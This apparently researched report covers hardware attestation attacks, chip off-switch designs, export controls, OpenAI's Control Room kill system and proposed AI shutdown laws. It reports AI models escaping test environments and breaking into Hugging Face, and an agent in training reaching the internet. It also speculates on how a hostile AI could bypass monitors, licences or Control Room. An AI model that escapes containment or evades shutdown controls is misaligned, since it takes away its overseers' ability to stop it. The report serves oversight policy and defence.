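Chuang and colleagues answer that many customers buy these products because they don't trust the host. Their main examples are blockchain services that let strangers contribute servers from anywhere and admit any machine with a valid attestation. They also studied BuilderNet, a blockchain service that relies on TDX and handles millions of dollars a month, and showed that a dishonest operator could steal its secrets and trade on them undetected.

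*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for blockchain researchers, includes a third view, from Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google until 2025. Glaze says that "no security layer has ever been bulletproof" and thinks it was a mistake to sell confidential computing as a way to stop trusting the host. Glaze sees its real use as making it too expensive for anyone to force a cloud company to hand over customers' data.

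The makers are right about what their documents promise. Their position matters little to a developer who rents servers from a large cloud company with guarded buildings and no motive to cheat. It's a serious problem for a government that wants to check what an AI company runs in the company's own data centre, because the company under inspection has unlimited access to the machines, and Intel and AMD exclude that case.

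### Software attacks and a $159 device in 2026

Several attacks published in 2026 don't require anyone to touch the server. In January a German team disclosed StackWarp, a flaw in five generations of AMD processors. It lets someone who controls the host run their own code inside a protected virtual machine, according to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*. Tom's Hardware reported that another attack on AMD servers, Fabricked, forged attestation reports using only software and worked every time.

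*Mior* (2026) describes a related attack that can also forge reports and read or change protected memory. The attacker needs control of the server's hypervisor, the program that runs its virtual machines, and of the firmware that starts the server. AMD dates its first fix for Mior to 12 August. The Hacker News reported in November that AMD would not give server makers the rest of the firmware until December. Customers then have to wait for the server makers, as owners of servers with the AMI controller flaw did.

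Google reviewed Intel's TDX in mid-2025 and found vulnerabilities there too. Intel has since fixed them, and there was no evidence that anyone had used them against Google's customers. Intel (2026) issued further updates in August for flaws it rated high severity.

The connection between a customer and a server can be insecure even when both chips are sound. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of the protocol that customers use to reach an attested machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can divert the connection so the customer checks a legitimate server but sends data to a malicious one. The protocol establishes which software is running but not where it is running. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The affected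 products include the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

In September, researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed DDRop, an interposer attack on current Intel and AMD servers. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the parts at $159. The researchers used the attack to make an Intel server issue a valid report with a false measurement, so that a virtual machine with a hidden back door would pass as a trusted one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls it the first attack to tamper with a fully updated TDX system instead of only reading from it. The attack works because the Intel and AMD processors can check whether memory is encrypted but not whether it is current.

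DDRop needs one short visit to install the device, and the rest of the attack runs in software. De Meulemeester and colleagues list several people who could make the visit, including a rogue technician, someone who handles the server during delivery, and staff acting under a government order.

A hostile AI system can't open a server case, but if it already controlled the host's software, it would have to persuade or pay a technician only once. It would not need a technician to use Mior or Fabricked if the owner had not yet installed the fixes. Owners can eventually fix those software flaws with updates, but the weakness behind TEE.fail stays in the chip.

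### Guards, seals and a list of known processors

The forum post divides the problem into three layers. Encryption keeps the work secret, measurement identifies the software, and custody concerns who physically controls the machine and whether they have protected it from tampering. Intel and AMD supply encryption and measurement but leave custody to the owner.

At the time of the post, a TDX report from Google's cloud had no signature from Google showing that the machine was in a Google building. The writer, who works for a company that builds on this technology, says that Google's published firmware produces an identical-looking report on a server in a basement. Microsoft and Amazon sign such a statement for their clouds, although Amazon's system doesn't encrypt memory the way Intel's and AMD's do.

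After the 2025 attacks, every blockchain network that published a response limited who could join, if it had not already done so. None continued to accept a valid attestation as sufficient. Chuang and colleagues describe two ways to impose such limits. Customers can require proof that the machine is in a secure cloud building, or keep a list of individual processors known to be in safe places and refuse all others.

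Two schemes would make such proof easier to get. Intel has published a way for a server's owner to sign a statement that they control a particular processor. If the owner resets the processor, the old statement becomes invalid, which limits the use of a stolen identity. Intel had not released the tools for this when the post appeared. Under the other scheme, Proof of Cloud, human witnesses go to confirm that a processor is where its operator says it is. At ten minutes each, checking 20,000 processors would take more than 3,300 hours.

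A reader of the post objected that this approach amounts to trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The writer largely agreed, but replied that physical custody was the missing piece and that large cloud companies can supply it. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control. The writer reports that TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes once someone has reached the machine, so most of the protection comes from the guards and locks.

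A signed statement from the owner is worth much less when the owner is the one under suspicion. An inspector checking an AI company would have to list each processor's identity when the company installs it, seal the server's case, and reject reports from any processor not on the list. The list would stop the company from using a key taken from a server it had bought and opened elsewhere. The seals and Aarne's cameras would protect the listed processors.

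Spot checks can't replace the seals. Suppose ten servers out of 10,000 contain an interposer. An inspector who opens 1,000 at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the company has already taken what it wanted and removed the interposers, the chance is zero, but a broken seal would still show that somebody had opened the case. IAEA inspectors at Natanz similarly counted the centrifuges in person because they could not rely on information from the plant itself.

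Cameras and electronic locks also rely on firmware and signing keys, so an attacker can forge their records in similar ways. At some point someone both sides trust has to go to the building and look at a seal, and that person becomes an insider, as do the guards.

Governments can also compel insiders to cooperate. According to speculation in the forum post, an American court order or security demand could force a cloud company to give access to a server and the chip maker to disclose the processor's keys, and forbid both from telling the customer. The post cites no public case of this, but a foreign government asked to rely on attestations from American chips would have to consider the possibility.

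Chips that resist tampering would reduce the dependence on guards. Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is building in physical protection, apparently for its reprogrammable Versal chips and not the processors in AI servers. The Trustless TEE Initiative, a research project, is working on open hardware whose keys would be very hard to extract even in a laboratory, but according to the forum post, that is expected to take years. An AI company that wants outsiders to believe its attestations can put seals and cameras on its existing servers much sooner.

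## Off-switches built into AI chips

Seals and cameras protect only the servers that inspectors can reach. They don't help with AI chips that have been stolen or smuggled, or whose owners refuse inspection. Some researchers therefore want to build the off-switch into the chip itself. The chip would run only while it held an unexpired, signed licence, and the issuer could stop it by not renewing the licence.

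*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes in detail a chip with a built-in off-switch. It is a dead man's switch, like the handle a train driver has to keep holding, so the chip stops when its licence runs out unless someone brings it a new one. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection.

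### How a chip would check its licence

Petrie proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Every block does a simple job that the rest of the chip depends on. One might perform part of an addition, and another might send data left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. Each block has a usage allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its job and the chip's calculations come out wrong.

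A block goes through these steps:

1. It starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on.
2. It generates a random nonce, which the chip's owner passes to the authoriser.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
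5. The allowance falls by one with each operation the block performs.

The nonce prevents the owner from using the same licence twice. On Petrie's assumptions, the chance that a new nonce matches any licence issued to a million chips over five years is below one in 10²⁵. The block holds only a public key, so a thief who opens the chip finds no secret to copy. Researchers could forge attestations from the Intel servers in the TEE.fail attack because those servers did hold a secret.

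Petrie estimates that a block would need about 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them for checking the signature. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie's design is meant to reverse the usual situation in computer security, where an attacker needs only one way in and defenders have to block them all. If an attacker has to disable all 1,000 blocks, and has a 99% chance of disabling each one without damaging the chip, the chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Each extra block makes the attack harder, whereas each extra link in an attestation chain gives the attacker another chance.

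The calculation assumes that the blocks fail independently. A flaw in the circuit that checks signatures would open every block of that type at once, and so would a stolen signing key. To guard against flawed circuits, Petrie proposes mixing several types of block on one chip, much as weapon designers pair two different strong links. Some blocks would use a counter instead of random numbers, and others would use a different kind of cryptography.

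One type of block would use no cryptography. It would share 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each monthly licence would have to contain 50 of them, which the block would pick at random. After five years and about 100 licences, an eavesdropper might know half of the secret bits. To forge a licence, they would then have to guess the 25 or so bits they didn't know, which would take about 2²⁵ attempts, or roughly a year at one per second. This is weak by the standards of modern cryptography, but a mathematical breakthrough that defeated the other blocks wouldn't affect it.

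Petrie aims to stop people from using 10,000 or more chips without permission, so unlocking a single chip in a laboratory would not defeat the scheme. The scheme is mainly meant to counter a secret private project with a budget of about $1 billion. A government that possesses the chips and may have helped make them is a harder case. For that, Petrie recommends auditing the final design, then taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for changes.

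### A design without a prototype

Petrie reports no prototype or simulation. The claim that the blocks would fit on a chip is reasonable, since their estimated size comes from published circuits for similar tasks, but the claim that they would resist a determined attacker is untested. Petrie also acknowledges that thousands of extra blocks could complicate a chip's layout, and that a flaw in them could cause false trips that stop legitimate users. Because the flaw would be in hardware, a software update might not be able to fix it.

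Designing and making a new chip takes years, and replacing the older ones takes longer. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had the switch, chips without it would provide half of the total after ten months and about 6% after 40 months (½⁴). But the old chips would still work and could still run any AI system they can run today.

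Petrie had earlier proposed a version that needs only new firmware and the security hardware already in chips. It would be the quickest to introduce, but a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip might have to defeat only one component.

### Rules about the work itself

A licence of this kind doesn't reveal what the chip is computing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious system, commissioned by ARIA, a British government research funding agency. A second processor, called the guarantee processor, would sit with the AI chip inside a secure enclosure and check the chip's work against agreed rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering.

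| | Embedded off-switch | Flexible guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| What it enforces | The chip runs only with a current licence | The chip's work follows agreed rules |
| What does the checking | Thousands of fixed circuits inside the chip | A guarantee processor in a secure enclosure |
| What it has to know about the work | Nothing | Enough to apply the rules |
| Changes needed | A new chip design | Options range from new hardware to changes in firmware and software |

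In principle, flexible guarantees could let a company serve an approved model to its customers while blocking a large, unapproved training run on the same chips, whereas the off-switch would allow both or neither. But a processor that checks the work has to run a program that needs its own updates and signing keys, so this approach has many of the weaknesses of an attestation chain. Although Petrie and Aarne call one of their designs "interlock-based", it still relies on a processor to determine what is allowed, so it isn't an interlock in the same sense as the switch in a microwave's door.

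The two ideas could eventually merge. Petrie suggests that later versions of the off-switch might issue licences for particular model weights, or keep a signed record of the computations each block has allowed, but leaves both to future work.

### A physical stop that depends on keys

The off-switch combines the two approaches to control. Like an interlock, it can stop a chip whatever the software does, because each block treats everything outside itself as untrusted. But the chip needs a valid signature to run, so the off-switch's reliability depends on how secure the keys are and how trustworthy the people who hold them are.

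The off-switch would also work well with a circuit breaker. A block's allowance returns to zero when the chip loses power, so even after the breaker was closed again, the chips would need new licences before an AI system could restart. But any power failure that outlasted the backup supply would also leave a whole data centre waiting for licences.

Declining to renew a chip's licence is a slow way to stop it when used alone. Petrie suggests licences last for days, so that a broken network connection doesn't stop the chips, but an AI model could copy itself to another site over a fast connection in minutes. The allowance also counts operations instead of hours, so a licence meant for one day at full speed would last ten days at a tenth of that speed. The method suits slow problems, such as stolen chips or a company that ignores its regulator, but staff would still need the breaker in an emergency.

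Licences also create traffic across an air gap. Petrie estimates that the nonces amount to about 10 kilobytes of outgoing data, apparently for each chip, and acknowledges that operators of air-gapped data centres may worry about leaks. If 100,000 chips each sent that much twice a day, the site would send out 2 gigabytes daily. At that rate, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take 500 days even if all the traffic were stolen data, but a password or signing key would fit in a single message.

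### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia, whose chips any such rule would have to cover, rejects built-in off-switches. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* points out that its graphics chips run in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, as well as in AI data centres. It argues that a hard-wired kill switch would be "a permanent flaw beyond user control", because owners couldn't remove it and hackers and hostile governments would have a single point to attack.

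Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted people's communications but let the government read them using keys held in reserve. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and people were reluctant to trust a system they knew had a back door. Nvidia also rejects the comparison with phones that can be locked or wiped remotely, because a phone's owner controls that feature and can choose not to use it. It likens a chip that has a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

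Petrie doesn't discuss Nvidia's objections, but parts of the design are relevant to them. Several independent parties could each hold a share of the key, and a set number of them would have to cooperate to issue a licence. Different batches of chips could also use different keys, so a thief who obtained one key could unlock only some of the chips.

Another reply is that the switch would not be secret. The owner of a licensed chip would know about it, because the owner has to pass on the requests for licences, whereas much of Nvidia's argument concerns secret back doors and switches that work without the user's knowledge. Outsiders could also inspect the design, as they can with Caliptra, the open root of trust. Petrie says that other parties' confidence would depend on a detailed investigation of the design, manufacturing and handling of keys.

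The switch would also do much less than the Clipper Chip, whose keys exposed what people wrote. A licensing key could only let a chip keep working or let it stop. One of Petrie's security goals is that nobody should be able to use the blocks to take data from a chip or alter its results. The proposal covers AI accelerators, so it would not affect game consoles, but hospitals that run AI on rented accelerators would depend on the licences.

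These replies deal well with secrecy and spying but are less convincing about the single target, because the licensing service would become one. Petrie's calculation of nonces assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which makes two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. No committee could consider them one by one, so each key holder would need a server that signs automatically and is nearly always available. If all the holders ran the same software, one flaw in it could expose every share of the key.

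Nvidia is also right that part of the design would be permanent. Petrie wants the public key built into the chip's wiring so that nobody can alter it, but nobody could then replace it if the matching private key leaked. MSI's customers have the same problem because the company's Boot Guard keys were stolen.

### China's suspicions and the Chip Security Act

A real example of the lost trust Nvidia warned about came in 2025, when Chinese officials questioned the company about alleged backdoors in its chips. Nvidia denies that any exist. By late 2026 it was also under pressure in Washington because its chips were reaching China despite US export controls. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips into China.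 He maintained that the company had complied with the law.

The main bill aimed at smuggling, the Chip Security Act, would make chips easier to find. Eight House members from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The draft would require the Secretary of Commerce to issue standards for "chip security mechanisms" (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Within a year of becoming law, a more specific version offered as an amendment that August would require covered chips to have a way to verify their location before they are exported or transferred within a foreign country (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). According to PRIA's *Chip Security Act*, a page that tracks the bill, it would also set a timetable for adding further safeguards, and opponents of kill switches may reasonably ask what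 those would be.

A location check is a form of attestation. In one method, a server in a known place sends the chip a nonce and times its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Such a reply to a server in Singapore could show that the chip isn't in mainland China. The owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without a key taken from the chip or an accomplice chip near the server.

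Knowing a chip's location doesn't stop the chip from running or reveal who is using it. A Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that pass every check. The US government addressed that problem separately. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, explains that export rules issued on 16 November bar China from renting large quantities of the AI chips it may not buy. The rules also require a licence to export AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. This licence is a government permit, which the chip itself doesn't check.

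The bill has had support from both parties but had not become law by early December 2026. The Republican senator Tom Cotton is the lead sponsor of the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. In November senators were considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China, but it doesn't name the bills.

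Industry and the bill's sponsors disagree about whether location checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports*, 2026). Foster said the company never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

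Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it was expanding its export-control programmes. Cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips will have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) describes the software as a tool that verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products for audits by the Commerce Department. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) quotes the company as saying the purpose is to combat "possible smuggling and diversion".

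The requirement also weakens one of Nvidia's arguments. The company had contrasted hardware kill switches with optional software that the user controls, but the software is no longer optional for these customers. It is still a way of reporting on chips, and nothing in the announcement suggests that Nvidia could use it to turn them off.

Location checks would help an off-switch too. In Petrie's main design, a request for a licence is only a random number and doesn't identify the chip that produced it. A customer with 10,000 legitimate chips could leave some idle and use their licences for smuggled ones. The authoriser could limit how many chips that customer ran, but would need some other check to know which chips they were and where they were located.

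### The key holder as an insider

Someone who controls the licensing keys could halt every chip that depends on them, or keep those chips running when others want them stopped, whereas a person who can disable a circuit breaker affects one building. Petrie mentions national regulators and groups of countries as possible authorisers, but the paper does not cover how they would decide.

Sharing the keys reduces both dangers, but with a trade-off between them. If a licence needs signatures from *k* of *n* holders, any *k* holders acting together can keep the chips running, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can halt them by refusing to sign.

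| Signatures needed | Holders who can keep the chips running | Holders who can halt the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

The last two numbers in each row add up to *n* + 1. With five holders, making it harder for some holders to keep the chips running against the others' wishes therefore makes it easier to halt them. Only adding holders can make both harder. If safety matters most, all five should have to sign, so that any one of them can stop the chips. But any one holder could then threaten to shut down hospitals or banks that rely on the chips.

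International agreements would make that threat more serious. If the United States and China both had to sign every licence, each could halt the other's data centres during an unrelated dispute. Both might want that power in an AI emergency, but neither is likely to let a rival hold it the rest of the time. A country with no share of the key would be worse off, because it would depend on other countries to keep its chips working.

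The number of key holders also means little if one authority can give orders to enough of them. Five companies in the same country may all have to obey the same court, which could order them either to keep signing or to stop. Their customers would also press them to keep signing, since every refusal would interrupt a paid service. To count as independent, the holders would need to be in different countries and have different sources of income.

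Lost keys are also a danger. Petrie notes that the chips would stop permanently if someone destroyed every copy, and therefore recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places. Backups protect against a saboteur who wants to destroy the key, but they also create more copies that a smuggler or a rogue AI system could try to steal.

An AI system running on licensed chips couldn't sign its own licence, but it might not need to if signing is automatic. Chips in Petrie's design stop by default, but a server that automatically signs 23,000 licences a second keeps them running until somebody intervenes. An official who misses a warning or believes a false report therefore leaves them on. The key holders could make stopping the default again by having the signing server shut down each day unless a named officer at each organisation approved another day. Those officers would have to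 look at the evidence each time, and after a few hundred uneventful days they might approve out of habit.

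## OpenAI's Control Room and offline training

Petrie's off-switch exists only as a design, but OpenAI already runs a software system on a similar principle. A research job at OpenAI can use an AI model only while a central service called Control Room keeps renewing its permission. Each permission lasts seconds instead of days, so Control Room can cut off a job's access much faster than an expiring chip licence could.

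OpenAI announced Control Room in November 2026. In July of that year, OpenAI models being tested had left their environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Scientific American reported. OpenAI then paused some of its training, moved its most advanced training offline and built a faster way to stop it. Meanwhile, members of Congress proposed a law on AI kill switches.

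### Pauses in August and September

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes several kinds of pause. Immediately after the July incident, the company stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model repeatedly attempts tasks, and the training strengthens behaviour that scores well.

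OpenAI put its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Other work resumed job by job under stricter isolation, and the company said meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays". In mid-August it still had many jobs to move to the more secure environments.

About a month later, on 20 September, an AI agent in training still reached the public internet. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. The company also decided not to resume training the model involved.

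Vermeer, the RAND scientist, doubted that companies would want to use a kill switch. OpenAI's pauses show that a developer will sometimes stop a model despite the drawbacks, but the models it paused were research models with no paying customers. Shutting down a model that millions of people use would be a harder decision, and the pauses are little evidence of what OpenAI would decide.

### Two and a half hours from alert to stop

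The September incident shows where a kill path can lose time. Stan gives the intervals from OpenAI's own incident report.

| Time since the agent first got through | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12 minutes | The monitoring system raises an alert |
| About 15 minutes | A member of staff acknowledges it |
| About 2 hours 40 minutes | Staff stop the training run by hand |

The run should have stopped automatically after the alert, but it didn't. About nine-tenths of the delay came after a person had acknowledged the problem, so faster detection would have made little difference. Staff may have assumed that the automatic stop had worked. At Trinity's data centre in Michigan, Tom Roberts made the opposite mistake and believed for years that a live power-off button was disabled. In both cases, a test would have shown whether the safeguard worked.

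Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a rule for such delays that OpenAI had already announced in August. The monitoring tools should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they should pause the run immediately. A dangerous run can therefore continue for an hour after the problem is detected, even if everyone follows the rule.

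OpenAI's August announcement applies the second deadline to alerts about a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the September alert was one of these, staff stopped the run about two hours late. The rule rightly requires staff to stop the run when they are unsure. But it relies on a person to act at the deadline, and if nobody does, the run continues.

A computer with a 10-gigabit connection could send out eleven copies of a one-terabyte model in two and a half hours, but only about 4% of one copy in 35 seconds. The agent in September only sent questions to an outside chatbot, which was less serious. A password or a harmful command can get out in well under a second, so even a very fast stop can't undo everything.

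### How Control Room stops a job

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job that uses a model, including training, testing and data processing. Two Chinese news reports explain how it works: IT之家's *35秒内“叫停”失控的AI智能体，OpenAI部署“控制室”系统* (2026) and 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). A job goes through these steps:

1. The researcher who starts the job requests a unique identifier for it from Control Room.
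2. The job attaches this identifier to every request it sends to the inference engine, the software that runs the model and produces its output.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission to run.
4. If a researcher or an automatic monitor decides to stop the job, Control Room marks its identifier as stopped.
5. The engine refuses the job's next request, so the model produces no more output for it.

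Refusing output also stops reinforcement learning, because the training depends on the model continuing to attempt tasks. The researchers need only the job's identifier and don't have to find every machine involved in the run. This removes one cause of delay in a kill path, which is working out which mechanism will stop the job without disturbing others.

OpenAI says that output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. The delay comes from a cache, which lets the engine reuse a recent approval from Control Room for a short time. Without the cache, the engine would have to check with Control Room before every request, and a large training run may make a huge number of requests. If someone stops the job just after the engine has stored an approval, the job keeps running until that approval expires.

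OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero, according to IT之家. That would probably make false trips more common. When the engine can reuse a recent answer, many jobs should be able to continue through a ten-second fault in Control Room. If the engine had to check with Control Room every time, the same fault would interrupt all of them at once. OpenAI could keep the cache but have Control Room also send the engine an immediate message to delete the stored answer. If the message got lost, the job would still stop when the answer expired.

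The check happens when a job makes a new request, so it wouldn't by itself interrupt a long answer already in progress. To guarantee 35 seconds, the engine must either keep its answers short or be able to cut them off.

### What happens when Control Room fails

If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the engine refuses requests until the service recovers. 凤凰网 reports that this protection covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, those using its most advanced models, and that the company is extending it to other research. The system does not cover the models that customers use. OpenAI says these run on more centralised infrastructure with its own procedures for taking a model offline.

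Control Room is designed so that the engine stops if it loses its connection to Control Room. With a conventional stop command, the machine keeps running if the command gets lost, much as OpenAI's training run did in September when the automatic stop failed.

It doesn't do the same for a lost connection between the monitor and Control Room. If a monitor's order to stop a job never arrives, nothing prompts Control Room to withdraw the job's permission. OpenAI could close this gap by withdrawing a job's permission whenever Control Room loses contact with its monitor. It could also make a job's permission expire 30 minutes after a serious alert unless someone has cleared it. The August rule would then stop the run even if everyone on duty hesitated.

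All frontier research depends on Control Room, and because the service fails closed, an outage would stop that research. If Control Room were unavailable for 0.1% of the year, research would stop for almost nine hours (0.001 × 8,760). Engineers who lose a day's work to such an outage may ask for a way around the check, as Trinity's managers did with their power-off buttons. A hostile model or an insider could use such a bypass to keep a job running, so it would need at least as much protection as Control Room itself.

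### Training without the internet

On 23 October OpenAI announced that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) links the decision to the series of incidents. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which also covers the resumption of frontier training, notes that a model in development may not have finished its safety training, so it can be riskier than the version customers eventually use.

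Offline training may not be fully air-gapped. OpenAI's August announcement describes controls meant to prevent a breach of one job or supporting service from being enough alone to reach the internet or the company's other networks. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) adds that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that its model has reached the internet, a precaution that would make little sense if no route existed. OpenAI seems to rely on several barriers between connected systems, which is easier to work with than an air gap but leaves more to attack.

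Even a complete air gap wouldn't guarantee isolation, since people carried Stuxnet across the one at Natanz. A model that is learning to use websites or install software needs up-to-date copies of them inside its offline environment, and researchers have to take results out. OpenAI can inspect transfers in both directions but can't block them all.

OpenAI no longer treats isolation as sufficient. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the July incident showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. A model without a fast connection to the outside can do less in the 35 seconds before it stops, and Control Room can end a job whose isolation has failed. Isolation and Control Room are only partly independent, though, because an attacker who took over enough of the underlying servers might defeat both.

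### A fail-closed stop made of software

Control Room is a fail-closed software stop. It isn't a physical interlock, because it prevents output only if the inference engine carries out the check. It also isn't an attestation, because it doesn't give anyone outside OpenAI a signed statement about what the company's machines are running.

The system's attack surface includes Control Room, the inference engine, the cache and the identifiers. An altered engine could skip the check, and a model that gained administrator rights over the engine's servers might try to alter it. It is also harder to ensure that the system stops after tampering than after a breakdown, because an engine can easily detect that Control Room has stopped answering, but not that an intruder has made it answer "yes" instead of "no".

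A single researcher can order a job stopped. A malicious employee could use this power to interrupt research, but the company could recover. Restarting a job after a serious alert should require a second person's approval, as the most dangerous actions involving nuclear weapons do.

OpenAI, which built Control Room, has been fairly open about failures and disclosed the failed automatic stop within a week. But the public has only the company's own account of how reliable the system is, including the 35-second maximum. Hospitals similarly had no good way to check assurances about the Therac-25 from its maker, AECL.

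A software stop is easier to test than a data centre's power-off button, because OpenAI can stop a small research job with little disruption. If it stopped ten such jobs a day for 300 days without a failure, it could be 95% confident that fewer than one stop in 1,000 (3 ÷ 3,000) fails under those conditions. The tests would have to include the monitor and the night-shift staff, because in September the problem arose after the alert and before the stop.

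Tests like these don't cover a model that is trying to defeat the system. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organised, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. Nobody can measure what the next model will be able to do to the software around it in the way Sandia's engineers could measure when a capacitor melts.

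### Adding a breaker or an outside check

A power cut-off and an attestation would cover different weaknesses in Control Room.

| Problem | Control Room | Power cut-off | Outside attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control Room breaks down | Output stops | Still works | Stops nothing |
| An altered engine skips the check | The job may continue | Stops the job | May reveal the change |
| The model has already started another program | That program may continue | Stops the program | May not detect it |
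| Nobody orders a stop | The job continues unless a monitor acts | The job continues | Stops nothing |
| A copy runs on someone else's servers | No effect | No effect | Those servers don't report |

The third problem is that Control Room prevents a model from producing more output, but an agent may already have written and started an ordinary program that can keep running without the model. Cutting the power stops the program too, provided it is running in the same building.

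A power cut-off is better suited to training than to a public service. Stan, citing Bloomberg, notes that a large model may run in many countries at once, in buildings designed so that no single fault takes it down, some of which its developer may not control. A training run uses a known set of machines and regularly saves its progress. If a run on 10,000 chips saves every hour, a sudden cut loses half an hour's work on average, or 5,000 chip-hours, plus the time to restart. This is expensive, but a company that paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks can afford it.

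Any data centre that OpenAI uses already has circuit breakers. To make them a backstop, the company would have to decide who may open which ones, and when. A sensible rule would be to cut the power if a job is still producing output a minute after the order to stop it. The person at the breaker should check this using a power meter on the racks or another source independent of Control Room.

Attestation would be more useful to a regulator than to OpenAI's own staff. An outside auditor could examine a version of the inference engine, confirm that it requests permission from Control Room, and then use attestation to check remotely that each server had loaded that version. These checks wouldn't show that Control Room would respond correctly or that anyone would order a stop.

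Researchers change their software often, and every change produces a new hash. An auditor who had to approve each version of the engine would either slow the research down or start approving changes without reading them. OpenAI could avoid this by moving the permission check into a small, separate program that rarely changes and that every request has to pass through. The auditor would then need to examine only that program and the route requests take to it.

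Because of the 2025 attacks on Intel and AMD servers, the auditor would also need seals and a list of approved processors. With those in place, Control Room could sign and timestamp each stop order, and the servers could do the same for each refusal. The auditor could then measure the 35 seconds independently.

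## The AI shutdown laws proposed in 2026

OpenAI built Control Room by choice, so it could also weaken or remove it. Several proposals made in 2026 would require companies to be able to stop their most powerful models. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House as H.R. 9917. Federal policy at the time was voluntary. An executive order of 2 June asked companies to let the government assess their models' hacking abilities before release, according to an article on the website of Lieu's office.

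### Four capabilities, two thresholds

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would write the detailed rules through CISA, its cybersecurity agency, within 90 days of the bill becoming law. In the sponsors' text, dated 13 July, a covered company must be able to do four things:

1. Stop inference, which means stopping the model from producing output.
2. End users' access to the system.
3. Suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or DHS considers risky.
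4. Shut the system down.

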